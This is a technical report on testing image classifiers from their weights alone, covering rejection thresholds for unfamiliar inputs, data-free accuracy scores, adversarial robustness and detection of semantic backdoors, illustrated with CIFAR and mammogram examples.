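TIE's networks are small by current standards. The one for CIFAR-10 has five convolutional and two fully connected layers, and its accuracy of 85.5% is well below the 94% that Begon and Geurts got from a ResNet-50. None of the tests used full-size ImageNet photographs or medical images. A generator that covers the ways a 32-pixel image can fool a small network may cover a far smaller share of the ways a detailed mammogram can fool a large one.

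The only competing method in the reject-class test was the fixed noise class, which Bitterwolf and colleagues' analysis strongly suggests is weak. ODIN, energy and Mahalanobis distance appear in the second table only as scores applied to TIE's own networks. The experiments lack a control: an ordinary classifier with the same architecture and no reject class, scored by energy on all the OOD images. Without it, the results show that generated images work better than noise, but not that retraining with them works better than not retraining.

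Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) do compare their method with other detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy*. They warn that training with real or synthetic outliers can be expensive and can bias a detector towards those outliers. Their method fixes the weights of the last layer and adds weight vectors that stand for unfamiliar inputs, without generating any images. They report that it reduces FPR by an average of 7.70% on CIFAR-10 and 5.42% on a 200-class version of ImageNet, compared with the next-best method, and trains 7.2 times faster than a method that synthesises outliers. A developer considering TIE should first try an approach like this on the same network.

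A recipient with only the weights has no real images for step 2 of the loop. Chen and colleagues retrained detectors on synthetic images and got poor results, which suggests that class-representative inputs are a risky substitute for real images.

Developers who use a reject class should record how many held-out familiar images it wrongly rejects, and test it on unfamiliar photographs not used in training or in choosing the settings. Testing only on images from the same generator is not enough, because the network may have learned to recognise the generator.

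## Setting the rejection threshold without real data

A high AUROC means a detector ranks images well, but a reject option also needs a cut-off score. Adding 100 to every score would leave the AUROC unchanged and make the old cut-off useless. Published FPR figures, like the rejection rates Chen and colleagues report for C2IR, use a cut-off set on real in-distribution (ID) images.

Begon and Geurts treat setting a cut-off without ID images as a separate problem. With their DenseNet-121, the middle half of the 1C-Sum scores ran from −153.4 to −123.0 for CIFAR-10 test images and from −120.6 to −79.2 for Tiny ImageNet. A cut-off of −122 would work fairly well, but one couldn't find that number from the weights alone. Setting a cut-off can also be hard for a score with fixed bounds. At a temperature of 1,000, the median softmax scores for the two datasets were 0.898 and 0.899, so the cut-off would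 have to be accurate to less than a thousandth.

Outlier-free methods still rely on real in-distribution (ID) images to choose a threshold. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) holds out some of the training classes and treats them as unfamiliar. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) uses the threshold that best separates the classifier's correct predictions from its incorrect ones, so it needs labels. Gul and colleagues choose their threshold on a validation set.

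### Chow's rule

For ambiguous inputs, the costs of the possible outcomes can determine the threshold. C. K. Chow developed this approach in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs $\lambda$. Choosing the most probable class then costs $1 - \max_k P(k\mid x)$ on average, so the classifier should reject when

$$\max_k P(k\mid x) < 1-\lambda.$$

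If a wrong answer costs as much as 20 referrals to a radiologist, $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the threshold is 95%.

When some mistakes are worse than others, the tester has to compare the expected harm of each option. Suppose the tester scores the harm of a missed cancer as 100, a false alarm as 10 and a referral as 3. For an image with a 4% probability of cancer, the expected harm is 4 for answering "healthy" and 9.6 for answering "cancer". Both are higher than 3, so the classifier should refer the image, even though its top probability is 96%. If the probability of cancer is 2%, the expected harm of answering "healthy" falls to 2, and the classifier should give that answer.

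Chow's rule needs no images to set the threshold, but it assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, note that softmax outputs are usually overconfident. If a classifier is right about only 90% of the images to which it gives 97%, its error rate on them is 0.10. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, those images should be rejected, but the rule accepts them because it calculates an error rate of 0.03. The tester needs labelled real images to discover this overconfidence.

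### Adding unfamiliar inputs to the costs

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend Chow's rule to OOD inputs. They add three costs: $\varepsilon_1$ for rejecting an ID image, $\varepsilon_2$ for answering on an OOD image, and $\varepsilon_3$ for rejecting an OOD image. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, $p_I$ and $p_O$ the densities of ID and OOD images, and $r(x)$ the expected cost of the best answer if the image is ID. Up to a common factor, answering costs

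$$(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x) + \pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_2,$$

and rejecting costs the same expression with $\varepsilon_1$ in place of $r(x)$ and $\varepsilon_3$ in place of $\varepsilon_2$. Answering is cheaper when

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)} < \varepsilon_1.$$

If $\pi$ is 0, this reduces to Chow's rule.

Suppose any wrong answer incurs a loss of 100, any rejection incurs a loss of 5, and 1% of inputs are OOD. For an image with a top probability of 98%, $r(x)$ is 2. The classifier should reject it if such images are more than about 3.1 times as common among OOD inputs as among ID ones. If only 0.1% of inputs are OOD, the ratio has to exceed about 32. The right cut-off therefore depends on where the classifier is used, even if the network and detector stay the same.

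A data-free tester can choose the costs $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ and perhaps guess $\pi$, but can't calculate $p_O(x)/p_I(x)$. C2IR, the angle and 1C-Sum rank images without estimating this ratio. Franc and colleagues describe a version without the costs, in which the user sets the minimum share of ID images and the maximum share of OOD images to accept, but tuning it requires real examples of both.

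The formula also explains why the detector with the best AUROC may not make the best reject option. In a simulation, Franc and colleagues required every detector to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. With the density ratio alone, the AUROC was 0.88 and the classifier got 15.7% of the accepted ID inputs wrong. Combining the ratio with $r(x)$ kept the AUROC at 0.88 but reduced the error rate to 13.3%. The gain was much smaller on real images. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, adding the softmax score to a nearest-neighbour detector reduced the error rate from 0.665% to 0.652%.

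### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

When OOD images are rare, most rejections can be false alarms, as in the earlier example of 1,000 images. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 inputs if C2IR rejected 58.91% of OOD images, as it did with CIFAR-100, and 5% of ID images.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD rejected | OOD accepted | ID wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
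|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59 | 41 | 4,995 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 589 | 411 | 4,950 | 10.6% |
| 10% | 5,891 | 4,109 | 4,500 | 56.7% |

If 1% of images are OOD, even a detector that caught all 1,000 of them would be correct in only 17% of its rejections, because the cut-off would still reject 4,950 ID images. Accepting 99% of ID images would reduce the false rejections to 990, but C2IR would then catch fewer OOD images, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many it would catch.

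The detector may still be worth using. When 1% of inputs are OOD, it reduces their share of accepted inputs to 0.44%. It wrongly rejects about 8.4 ID images for every OOD image it stops, so it is worth using if accepting an OOD image is more than 8.4 times as harmful as rejecting an ID image. When 0.1% of inputs are OOD, the ratio is about 85. These ratios slightly understate the benefit, because the classifier would have misclassified some of the wrongly rejected ID images.

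### Using class-representative inputs to set the threshold

A threshold set to accept 95% of the class-representative inputs would probably reject far too many real images. Synthetic images often have exaggerated confidence and activations, so they tend to look more typical of their class than real images do.

Begon and Geurts's results suggest that this error could be large for the softmax score. With their DenseNet-121, a quarter of the real CIFAR-10 test images had a top probability of about 99.7% or less. If a tester optimises every synthetic image until its probability reaches 99.9%, the cut-off will be at least 99.9%, and the detector will reject more than a quarter of the real images instead of the intended 5%. The cut-off would depend mainly on when the tester stopped optimising. Soft targets could cause the opposite error: if they produced images with top probabilities of about 67%,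 the cut-off would be even lower, and the detector might reject almost nothing.

C2IR has a further problem because it calculates its class averages from synthetic images. Those images will tend to be closer to the averages than real images are, so a cut-off set on them is likely to be too strict. Setting the cut-off on a separate batch of synthetic images would avoid scoring images against averages they helped to set, but synthetic images would still differ from real ones.

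This argument is an inference. A brief literature search found no experiment that set a threshold on inverted images and tested it on real ones. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest test. It used Stable Diffusion to generate 1,000 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes, then used those images to set a cut-off on a score that measures how badly a label fits an image. The true label should have scored below the cut-off for 95% of real images, but for some classes the share was lower. The cut-off was therefore too strict for those classes, even though diffusion images look far more realistic than most inverted ones.

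### What a few real images add

Even 100 real ID images are enough to catch a large error. If a cut-off truly accepts 95% of ID images, the acceptance rate measured on 100 of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{100}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points. The tester would usually measure between about 91% and 99%. This can't distinguish 95% from 93%, but it would easily expose a cut-off that rejects a quarter of real images.

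The same 100 images can set the cut-off through conformal prediction. The tester scores each image and uses the results as a calibration set. A new image $x$ then gets a p-value, which is low if few of the $n$ calibration images look as unfamiliar:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $s$ is the unfamiliarity score. The paper by Novello and colleagues prints the inequality the other way round, which would give the most unfamiliar images the highest p-values.

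If the tester rejects images with a p-value of 5% or less, they will reject at most 5% of ID images on average. This guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new ID image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The new image is then equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks. The tester rejects it only if it is among the five most unfamiliar, which has a probability of 5/101, or just under 5%. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but it doesn't limit how many OOD images the detector will miss.

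With $n$ images, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$ (*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, 2021), so a detector with a 5% threshold needs at least 19 images to reject anything.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the tester might have drawn, and a particular set can do worse. Novello and colleagues give the distribution of the actual false rejection rate as $\mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\, n+1-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)$ times the chosen level, rounded down. They checked the formula on 53 separate sets of 10,000 house-number images, and the results matched it closely. At a 5% level, it gives these ranges:

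| Real calibration images | Average share of ID images rejected | Range for nine out of ten calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5.0% | 0.3% to 14.6% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 3.9% to 6.2% |

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) makes the same criticism of the average guarantee and proposes a stricter cut-off level for small sets. For a reject option, a tester with 100 images can use the second-highest calibration score as the cut-off instead of the fifth-highest. By the Beta formula, this keeps the false rejection rate below 5% for about 96% of calibration sets, but the higher cut-off also lets more OOD images pass.

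### Why synthetic images break the guarantee

*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states the assumption formally: the ID images in the test must be exchangeable with the calibration images. Class-representative inputs fail this condition if their scores are distributed differently from those of real images. For example, suppose synthetic and real ID scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 1, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. The cut-off that accepts 95% of synthetic images is 1.645, which rejects 26% of the real ones. Generating more synthetic images would make the estimate of this cut-off more precise but would not correct the mismatch.

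Real images can violate the assumption too. Mammograms from the developer's hospital may not be exchangeable with those from another hospital's scanner, so the tester should collect the calibration images where the classifier will be used. The tester should also exclude OOD images from the calibration set. If five of the 100 images are OOD and have the five highest scores, the cut-off will lie among the OOD scores and the detector will reject few similar images.

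Bashari and colleagues take the cut-off from the scores of synthetic images but limit how far it can move from the scores of real ones. With 15 real images, 1,000 synthetic ones, a 95% target and their published settings, the final cut-off is either the synthetic cut-off or the highest real score, whichever is higher.

On average, this rule accepts at least 15/16 (93.75%) of real images, however poor the synthetic images are. Bashari and colleagues tested it on sets of possible labels, not on OOD detection, but the proof should carry over because it depends only on the ranks of the scores. The rule suits class-representative inputs because it corrects a cut-off that is too strict, but if the cut-off is too lax, the detector may still accept almost every input.

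### Setting the threshold during deployment

Begon and Geurts recommend adjusting the threshold after deployment and suggest three ways to do it. The most reliable is to have a person label some incoming images as ID or OOD. They expect to need only a few labels, because the tester is setting a single number. A few labels are reasonable for controlling false rejections, but measuring how many OOD images the detector catches takes more. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

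If nobody can label images, the tester can guess what share of the inputs is OOD and reject that share, starting with the highest scores. Even if the guess is right, some rejections can be wrong. In the earlier example of 20 ID and 10 OOD images, rejecting the highest-scoring third would catch 6 OOD images and wrongly reject 4 ID ones.

The last option is to split the scores into two groups so that the variance within the groups is as small as possible. Begon and Geurts limit this to OOD inputs that are stable and score very differently from ID ones. The OOD inputs also have to be fairly common. Suppose 99% of images are ID, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the other 1% all score 20. Separating the ID and OOD images gives an average within-group variance of about 8.3, while splitting at 5 gives 3.6, so the method would reject about half the ID images even though the OOD images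 are easy to separate.

A hospital with no real images at the start could instead base the cut-off on how many images its staff can review. If radiologists can review 50 extra images a day, the system can send them the 50 with the highest scores. They should also label a small random sample of all incoming images, because the high-scoring ones aren't representative. The ID images in the random sample can then form the calibration set.

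## Testing robustness with generated inputs

Class-representative inputs can also be used to test the classifier itself. A hospital choosing between two downloaded mammogram classifiers would like to know which is more accurate and which is easier to mislead before its radiologists have labelled any images. Dean and Sarkar proposed two scores for comparing networks in this way using only their weights.

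### Two scores from the weights alone

The first score measures how different the classes look to the network. The tester generates one input per class and records its feature vector $u^k$. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of classes:

$$\mathcal{M}_g = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{a=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K}\frac{u^a\cdot u^b}{\lVert u^a\rVert\,\lVert u^b\rVert}.$$

Dean and Sarkar expect a better network to share fewer neurons between classes, which lowers the cosines and raises the score. Suppose there are three classes and the cosine between any two different classes is 0.2. Of the nine entries in the sum, the three that compare a class with itself equal 1 and the other six equal 0.2. The total is 4.2, so the score is 1 − 4.2/9, or about 0.53.

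The second score uses DeepFool, which moves an input just across a nearby decision boundary. If $u^k_{\text{adv}}$ is the feature vector after the move, the score is

$$\mathcal{M}_{adv} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{u^k\cdot u^k_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert u^k\rVert\,\lVert u^k_{\text{adv}}\rVert}.$$

With three classes and cosines of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.4. A high score means the features have to change a lot before the classifier's answer changes. Dean and Sarkar suggest that a well-trained network should reach at least 0.8 on the first score and 0.35 on the second.

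### How well the scores track accuracy

Dean and Sarkar trained one ResNet18 on each of three datasets for 700 epochs. They gave the network 25% of the training images for the first 100 epochs, then increased the share every 100 epochs until it was training on all of them. At the end of each stage they measured test accuracy and computed both scores, averaging over five sets of generated inputs.

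| Dataset | Test accuracy, first to last stage | First score | Second score | Correlation with accuracy, first score | Correlation with accuracy, second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% to 94.0% | 0.783 to 0.829 | 0.323 to 0.372 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.6% to 72.3% | 0.707 to 0.811 | 0.306 to 0.426 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.8% to 53.1% | 0.709 to 0.845 | 0.307 to 0.495 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

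These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each was computed from seven checkpoints of a single run, in which the amount of data and the training time increased together. Almost anything that rises steadily during training would correlate with accuracy. For example, the checkpoint's number, from 1 to 7, has a correlation with accuracy of 0.97 for CIFAR-10, 0.98 for CIFAR-100 and 0.97 for Tiny ImageNet, about as high as the first score's correlations. Even with seven independent networks, a correlation of 0.82 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.97.

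Dean and Sarkar also say they chose these two scores because they were among the best found in an exhaustive search. Scores selected this way tend to do worse on new networks, and the paper doesn't test them on any.

The first score also isn't directly comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes. The entries that compare a class with itself always equal 1, and cosines between ReLU features can't be negative, so the score can't exceed $1 - 1/K$ for $K$ classes. This limit is 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for Tiny ImageNet. Multiplying the score by $K/(K-1)$ removes this effect. In the three-class example, it changes the score from 0.53 to 0.8, which is 1 minus the pairwise cosine of 0.2.

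The corrected scores still don't rank the three final networks by accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network scores 0.92, but the Tiny ImageNet network scores 0.85 with 53% accuracy, while the CIFAR-100 network scores 0.82 with 72%. Some of this mismatch may reflect how hard the datasets are, since a network can separate its classes well and still struggle with difficult photographs. But it makes a fixed cut-off of 0.8 hard to defend. The CIFAR-10 network failed the cut-off with 88.5% accuracy (a score of 0.794), while the Tiny ImageNet network passed with 50.9% (0.816). Testers who use the first score at all should use it only to compare networks trained for the same classes.

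### Whether the second score measures robustness

Dean and Sarkar recommend the second score to users who care more about adversarial attacks than about accuracy. However, they compared it only with accuracy on clean images, and left the comparison of robust and non-robust networks to future work. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, as it did for the robust ImageNet network that Santurkar and colleagues used. A score that closely followed clean accuracy would therefore rank such a network below an ordinary one, even though the robust network resists attacks better.

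Because the score measures distance in feature space, a network could also score well because it is fragile, with features that change greatly when the pixels change slightly. An attacker changes pixels, and what usually matters is how small a change is enough. Suppose that for network A, DeepFool crosses the boundary with a pixel change of length 0.1, and the cosine between the features before and after is 0.5. For network B, it needs a pixel change of length 2, and the cosine is 0.7. Network A contributes 0.5 to the score and network B only 0.3, although B withstands a change 20 times as large. Dean and Sarkar used feature space because they wanted a score between 0 and 1, which pixel distances don't give, and they assumed that an adversarial example close to the original in pixels would also be acceptable in feature space.

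A tester who runs DeepFool anyway should also record the pixel distance, which takes no extra work. This distance is measured from a class-representative input, whose activations often exceed those of real images, so it may be a poor guide to how far real images are from the boundary. It also depends on when the optimiser stopped, because a longer run usually pushes the input deeper into its class. Distances for two networks can be compared only if the optimiser used the same stopping rule for both.

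A simple experiment would settle the matter. It would take several pairs of networks with the same architecture and training images, with one network in each pair adversarially trained, and check whether the second score ranks the networks in the same order as an attack on real test images does.

### What the 2024 paper changes

Dean and Sarkar (2024), in *Novel Deep Neural Network Classifier Characterization Metrics with Applications to Dataless Evaluation*, fixed the most serious flaw in the earlier paper's design. They trained 35 separate ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and 35 on CIFAR-100, with five random initialisations for each of seven training-set sizes. Every network trained for 200 epochs, so training time no longer rose with the amount of data. They describe the earlier paper's accuracy predictions as inaccurate. They also dropped the DeepFool score, so this paper adds no evidence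 about robustness.

The new method generates many inputs per class. It first makes one seed for each class from noise, then restarts the optimisation for each class from the seeds of all the others. For CIFAR-10, this gives ten inputs per class, one from noise and nine that began as other classes. Dean and Sarkar then compute two averages:

1. The within-class similarity is the mean cosine between inputs of the same class. Subtracting two standard deviations gives what they call an upper bound on test accuracy.
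2. The between-class similarity is the mean cosine between inputs of different classes. Adding two standard deviations and subtracting the result from 1 gives a lower bound.

For CIFAR-100 with all the training data, the within-class mean was 0.933 with a standard deviation of 0.020, so the upper bound was 89.2%. The between-class mean was 0.290 with a standard deviation of 0.086, which gave a lower bound of 53.9%. The table compares some of the bounds with the measured accuracy.

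| Dataset and share of training data | Lower bound | Test accuracy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25% | 60.8% | 71.0% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 100% | 63.1% | 85.5% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 25% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 41.9% | 41.4% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 100% | 53.9% | 59.5% | 89.2% |

(Anyone checking the CIFAR-10 figures against the paper should know that two columns of its table look misprinted. The one headed as the between-class standard deviation appears to hold the mean plus two standard deviations, and the next repeats the CIFAR-100 values.)

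The bounds are wide, and on CIFAR-10 they hardly move even though more training data raised accuracy by 14.5 points. A user who saw only the bounds would have little reason to choose the more accurate network. For the two smallest CIFAR-100 training sets, accuracy fell below the lower bound. Dean and Sarkar reply that such poorly trained networks may not be worth using, but the method is meant to identify poorly trained networks, and it overestimated the accuracy of these. "Bound" is also too strong a word, because they derive no relation between a cosine and accuracy. They only observe that accuracy usually falls between the two numbers.

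The between-class average is the new paper's closest equivalent to the original first score. On CIFAR-10 it stayed between 0.22 and 0.25 at every training-set size. Calculated from the published averages, the correlation between class separation and accuracy is 0.95 for CIFAR-100 but only 0.54 for CIFAR-10, where the single run had given 0.99. With seven data points, a correlation of 0.54 could easily be due to chance. The networks and the formula differ slightly between the papers, so I wouldn't attribute the whole drop to the better design, but the first score clearly can't be relied on to rank CIFAR-10 networks.

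Within-class similarity did better than the separation score, with correlations of 0.97 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CIFAR-100, and may deserve more attention. But the paper averages over the five networks at each training-set size. When a user chooses between two downloaded networks, both were usually trained on plenty of data, and these averages don't show whether within-class similarity can rank such networks.

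Dean and Sarkar argue that the last layer's weight vectors should be almost at right angles in a well-trained network, and they found average angles of 89.98 to 89.99 degrees. But this score is easy to satisfy, since the CIFAR-10 networks with 71.0% accuracy had essentially the same average angle as those with 85.5%. An average near 90 degrees can also include pairs that are far from it, because positive and negative cosines cancel.

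They suggest using the method only to discard the worst candidates, then testing the rest on data. The evidence calls for some caution even in discarding candidates this way.

### Networks that memorise their labels

A network trained on randomly shuffled labels would be a good control for any such score. Such a network can fit its training set by memorising the labels, but it learns nothing that helps it classify new images, so a score that measures quality should be low for it.

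Neither Dean and Sarkar paper includes this control, but *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) does, for other measures of class separation. It uses real images to compare an untrained InceptionV3 network with one trained normally on ImageNet and one trained on ImageNet with shuffled labels. One measure is the energy distance, which is based on distances between the images' activations. By this measure, the network trained on shuffled labels separated its classes best, even though it had learned nothing useful. Its average distance between classes was 29.6, compared with 15.7 for the normally trained network and 13.6 for the untrained one.

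Their own measure is based on which products of a weight and an activation stand out for each class. It gave 0.008 for the untrained network, 0.012 with shuffled labels and 0.365 with normal training. It was the only one of the four measures they tried that rose consistently with normal training. None of the four measured the cosine between features or used generated inputs, so the results don't refute Dean and Sarkar's scores. But they show that a plausible measure of class separation can fail badly on a simple control. Developers of data-free scores could run the same control on CIFAR-10 with little compute.

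### Universal perturbations

DeepFool finds a different change for each image, while a universal perturbation is one faint pattern that changes the classifier's answer on many images. The universal perturbation is a more practical threat because an attacker can prepare it in advance and add it to every input.

The usual measure is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes when the pattern $\delta$ is added:

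$$\text{fooling rate} = \frac{\#\{x : c(x+\delta)\neq c(x)\}}{\#\{x\}},$$

where $c(x)$ is the predicted class. Finding $\delta$ normally requires a large set of training images. In 2018, Mopuri and colleagues proposed estimating it from class impressions, another name for class-representative inputs. A tester can do this in three steps:

1. Generate inputs for every class and keep some of them aside.
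2. Adjust a single pattern, with a limit on how much it may change any pixel, until it changes the predictions for as many of the other inputs as possible.
3. Add the pattern to the inputs kept aside and compute the fooling rate.

The result shows whether a single pattern can fool the network on many of its generated inputs. It doesn't give the fooling rate on real images, which could be higher or lower. The network often classifies generated inputs with very high confidence, which may make it harder to fool on them than on photographs. But the pattern may exploit some artefact that only generated inputs have.

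The fooling rate is easy to measure on real images because it needs no labels, only the classifier's predictions with and without the pattern. If the pattern changes the prediction for 60 of 100 images, the standard error is about 5 points, so the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The tester should repeat the count with random noise of the same strength. If the noise changes nearly as many predictions, the test shows only that the classifier is unstable.

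### Looking for backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a network. In the familiar kind, a small trigger such as a sticker makes the network predict a class the attacker chose. To create a semantic backdoor, which needs no trigger pattern, the attacker adds images of an unrelated subject to the training set and labels them as one of the known classes. For example, adding fruit images labelled "horse" trains a horse classifier to classify fruit as horses too.

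Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, used inverted images to look for semantic backdoors. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority hires a company to train a network on the authority's own data, then inspects the result. The authority knows the training data and the training recipe, and has trained 14 clean and 14 poisoned networks for comparison. This setup is far from data-free, but the paper's comparison of generated images with real ones is still useful here because few studies test both on the same task.

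Their method makes images that activate a class but differ from its training images:

1. Take a real training image of class $y$ and record its feature vector $h$.
2. Find a new feature vector that the last layer assigns to $y$ with high probability, while a penalty favours vectors with a low cosine similarity to $h$.
3. Optimise a convolutional generator until its output produces roughly those features and the class $y$. The generator is there to keep the image realistic.
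4. Repeat for ten images per class, rejecting any with a class probability below 50%.
5. Run the images through the suspect network and each clean reference network, and measure the cosine distance between their logits.

The method takes the standard deviation of these distances across the images, then the median across the clean networks. A high result suggests a backdoor. In the paper's main example, the attacker had hidden fruit and vegetables in the horse class of a CIFAR-10 network, and several of the images generated for "horse" looked like fruit.

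Berta and colleagues scored detection with Youden's J, the share of poisoned networks caught plus the share of clean ones cleared, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 on average, and perfect detection scores 1. With 28 networks, scores above about 0.3 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Networks tested | Inverted images | Real test images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
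| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt architecture | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| VGGFace2 (100 faces), ordinary training | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Imagenette, some attackers hiding the backdoor | 0.72 | 0.48 | Not reported |

In the first five rows, real test images did at least as well as inverted ones, and often much better. On the faces, inverted images were almost useless. Inverted images did better only in the last row, where some attackers knew the detection method and trained the poisoned network to imitate a clean one on ordinary training images. Real test images probably reveal less there because they resemble the images used to train the imitation, whereas inverted images test the network on other kinds of input. This is perhaps the best reason to use generated inputs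 even when a tester has real ones.

The ablation also compared ways to generate these inputs. Berta and colleagues tested three simpler versions of their method: optimising the pixels directly without a generator, merging the two optimisation steps into one, and inverting the network without trying to move away from the training images. The full method beat these versions at nearly every strength of the hidden attack. A tester who has only the weights has no real image for step 1, so they are limited to something close to the third version.

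Such a tester can still look through the generated images of each class for subjects that don't belong there. But the fruit appeared in images generated from an adversarially trained network, and those generated from ordinary networks are harder to recognise. Another sign might be that the network assigns unfamiliar images of every kind to one class, as often happened with the poisoned class. But clean networks also assigned far more unfamiliar images to some classes than to others, so this alone is weak evidence.

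Existing detectors offered little help. Berta and colleagues ran DFTND, which compares universal perturbations with those for single images, because a backdoor should make the two similar. It classified every CIFAR-10 network as clean, including all the poisoned ones. The highest score was 14.22, and the threshold for flagging a network was 100.

### Detecting and correcting attacks in use

The tests so far are for finding weaknesses before deployment. *DAD* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022) instead aims to detect adversarial images as they arrive and repair them, without retraining the classifier. Nayak and colleagues considered generating synthetic training data for this but decided against it because of the computation required, so DAD uses no generated inputs. That makes it a useful comparison for a tester deciding whether generating inputs is worth the effort.

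The detector is a small network that takes the classifier's logits as input. Nayak and colleagues first trained it on a different dataset, Tiny ImageNet, where they could make as many adversarial images as they wanted. They then adapted it to the target classifier using unlabelled test images, some clean and some attacked. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it detected 91.4% of the images altered by AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, and accepted 99.96% of the clean ones. With a weaker attack, IFGSM, it detected 79.7% of the altered images and accepted 90.9% of the clean ones.

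Images that the detector flags go to a filter that removes fine detail, where adversarial changes tend to be. Removing too much also destroys the picture, so DAD chooses the amount for each image. It increases the level of detail in steps. At each step it computes how similar the filtered image is to the original, and the fraction of ten runs, each with small random changes to the network, in which the classifier still gives the attacked answer. It stops when this fraction reaches the similarity, and keeps the previous level. For example, if the similarity is 0.5 and the fraction is 0.3 at one level, and they are 0.6 and 0.7 at the next, DAD keeps the first level.

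Together, the two parts raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 37.4% without retraining the network, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.02 points. Five defences that used the training data reached 38.5% to 54.4%, with clean accuracy between 81.3% and 87.3%. Most attacked images are still misclassified, and better detection would help little. When Nayak and colleagues assumed a perfect detector, the filter alone reached 40.3%.

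Two conditions of the test are unlikely to hold in a hospital. First, the test set contains an attacked copy of each image. This suits the adaptation step, which includes a term that pushes the detector's average output towards an even split between clean and attacked. If only one image in a thousand were attacked, the same term would push the detector to flag far too many. Second, the attacks were computed against the classifier alone. An attacker who knew about the filter could put the changes in the coarse detail that it keeps.

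DAD is called "data-free" because it doesn't use the classifier's training set, but it does need a supply of test images. A tester with these images could also calibrate a rejection threshold or measure a fooling rate on real images, which may be a better use of the first few hundred.

### Following up a failure or a pass

When a generated input exposes a failure, the network really does give that answer to that input. If a small change found by DeepFool moves an input across a decision boundary, that is enough to show that the network is fragile at that point. It doesn't show whether similar inputs will occur in use, so the tester should follow up with real images.

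Suppose the images generated for "horse" look like fruit. The tester can run 50 photographs of fruit through the classifier. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Berta and colleagues poisoned, about 90% of the backdoor images were classified as the poisoned class, while clean networks gave them that class at about the rate of chance. If the classifier labels 45 of the 50 photographs "horse", that confirms that fruit triggers the class. If it labels only 8 of them "horse", the tester should try the same photographs on another network with the same classes, because even a clean classifier must assign fruit to one of its classes. The network may still have a backdoor if the test doesn't confirm the suspicion, since the photographs may lack the feature that triggers it.

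A pass is much harder to interpret. If 300 labelled real images drawn at random from deployment produce no failures, the failure rate in deployment is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This calculation depends on the random draw. If 300 generated inputs produce no failures, the 1% bound applies only to further inputs from the same generator. Testing 30,000 generated inputs could tighten that bound, but it still wouldn't apply to images in deployment.

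To draw conclusions about how the classifier will perform in deployment, the tester needs a coverage argument, which is a reason to believe that the tested inputs represent a known share of the inputs the classifier will receive. If the generated inputs perfectly represented 60% of deployment images and the classifier passed on all of them, it could still fail on all of the other 40%. Without the 60% figure, the tester couldn't even conclude that the classifier fails on at most 40% of deployment images. None of the tests in this section supplies such a figure, and a network can pass them and still be faulty, as the poisoned networks that DFTND declared clean show.

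## Checking generated boundary inputs against deployment data

An argument that boundary inputs cover the deployment data has to start from the images the classifier receives. At least five kinds of image can cause problems, and boundary inputs can represent only some of them.

| What arrives | Example for a mammogram classifier | Could a boundary input stand in for it? |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous image of a known class | A borderline lesion | Yes, at least in its position between two classes |
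| A known class under changed conditions | A blurred scan, or one from a new scanner | Sometimes, if the change makes the classes harder to tell apart |
| A new class that looks familiar | A type of lesion missing from the training data | Only in part, because the classifier is often confident |
| An unrelated image | A chest X-ray | No |
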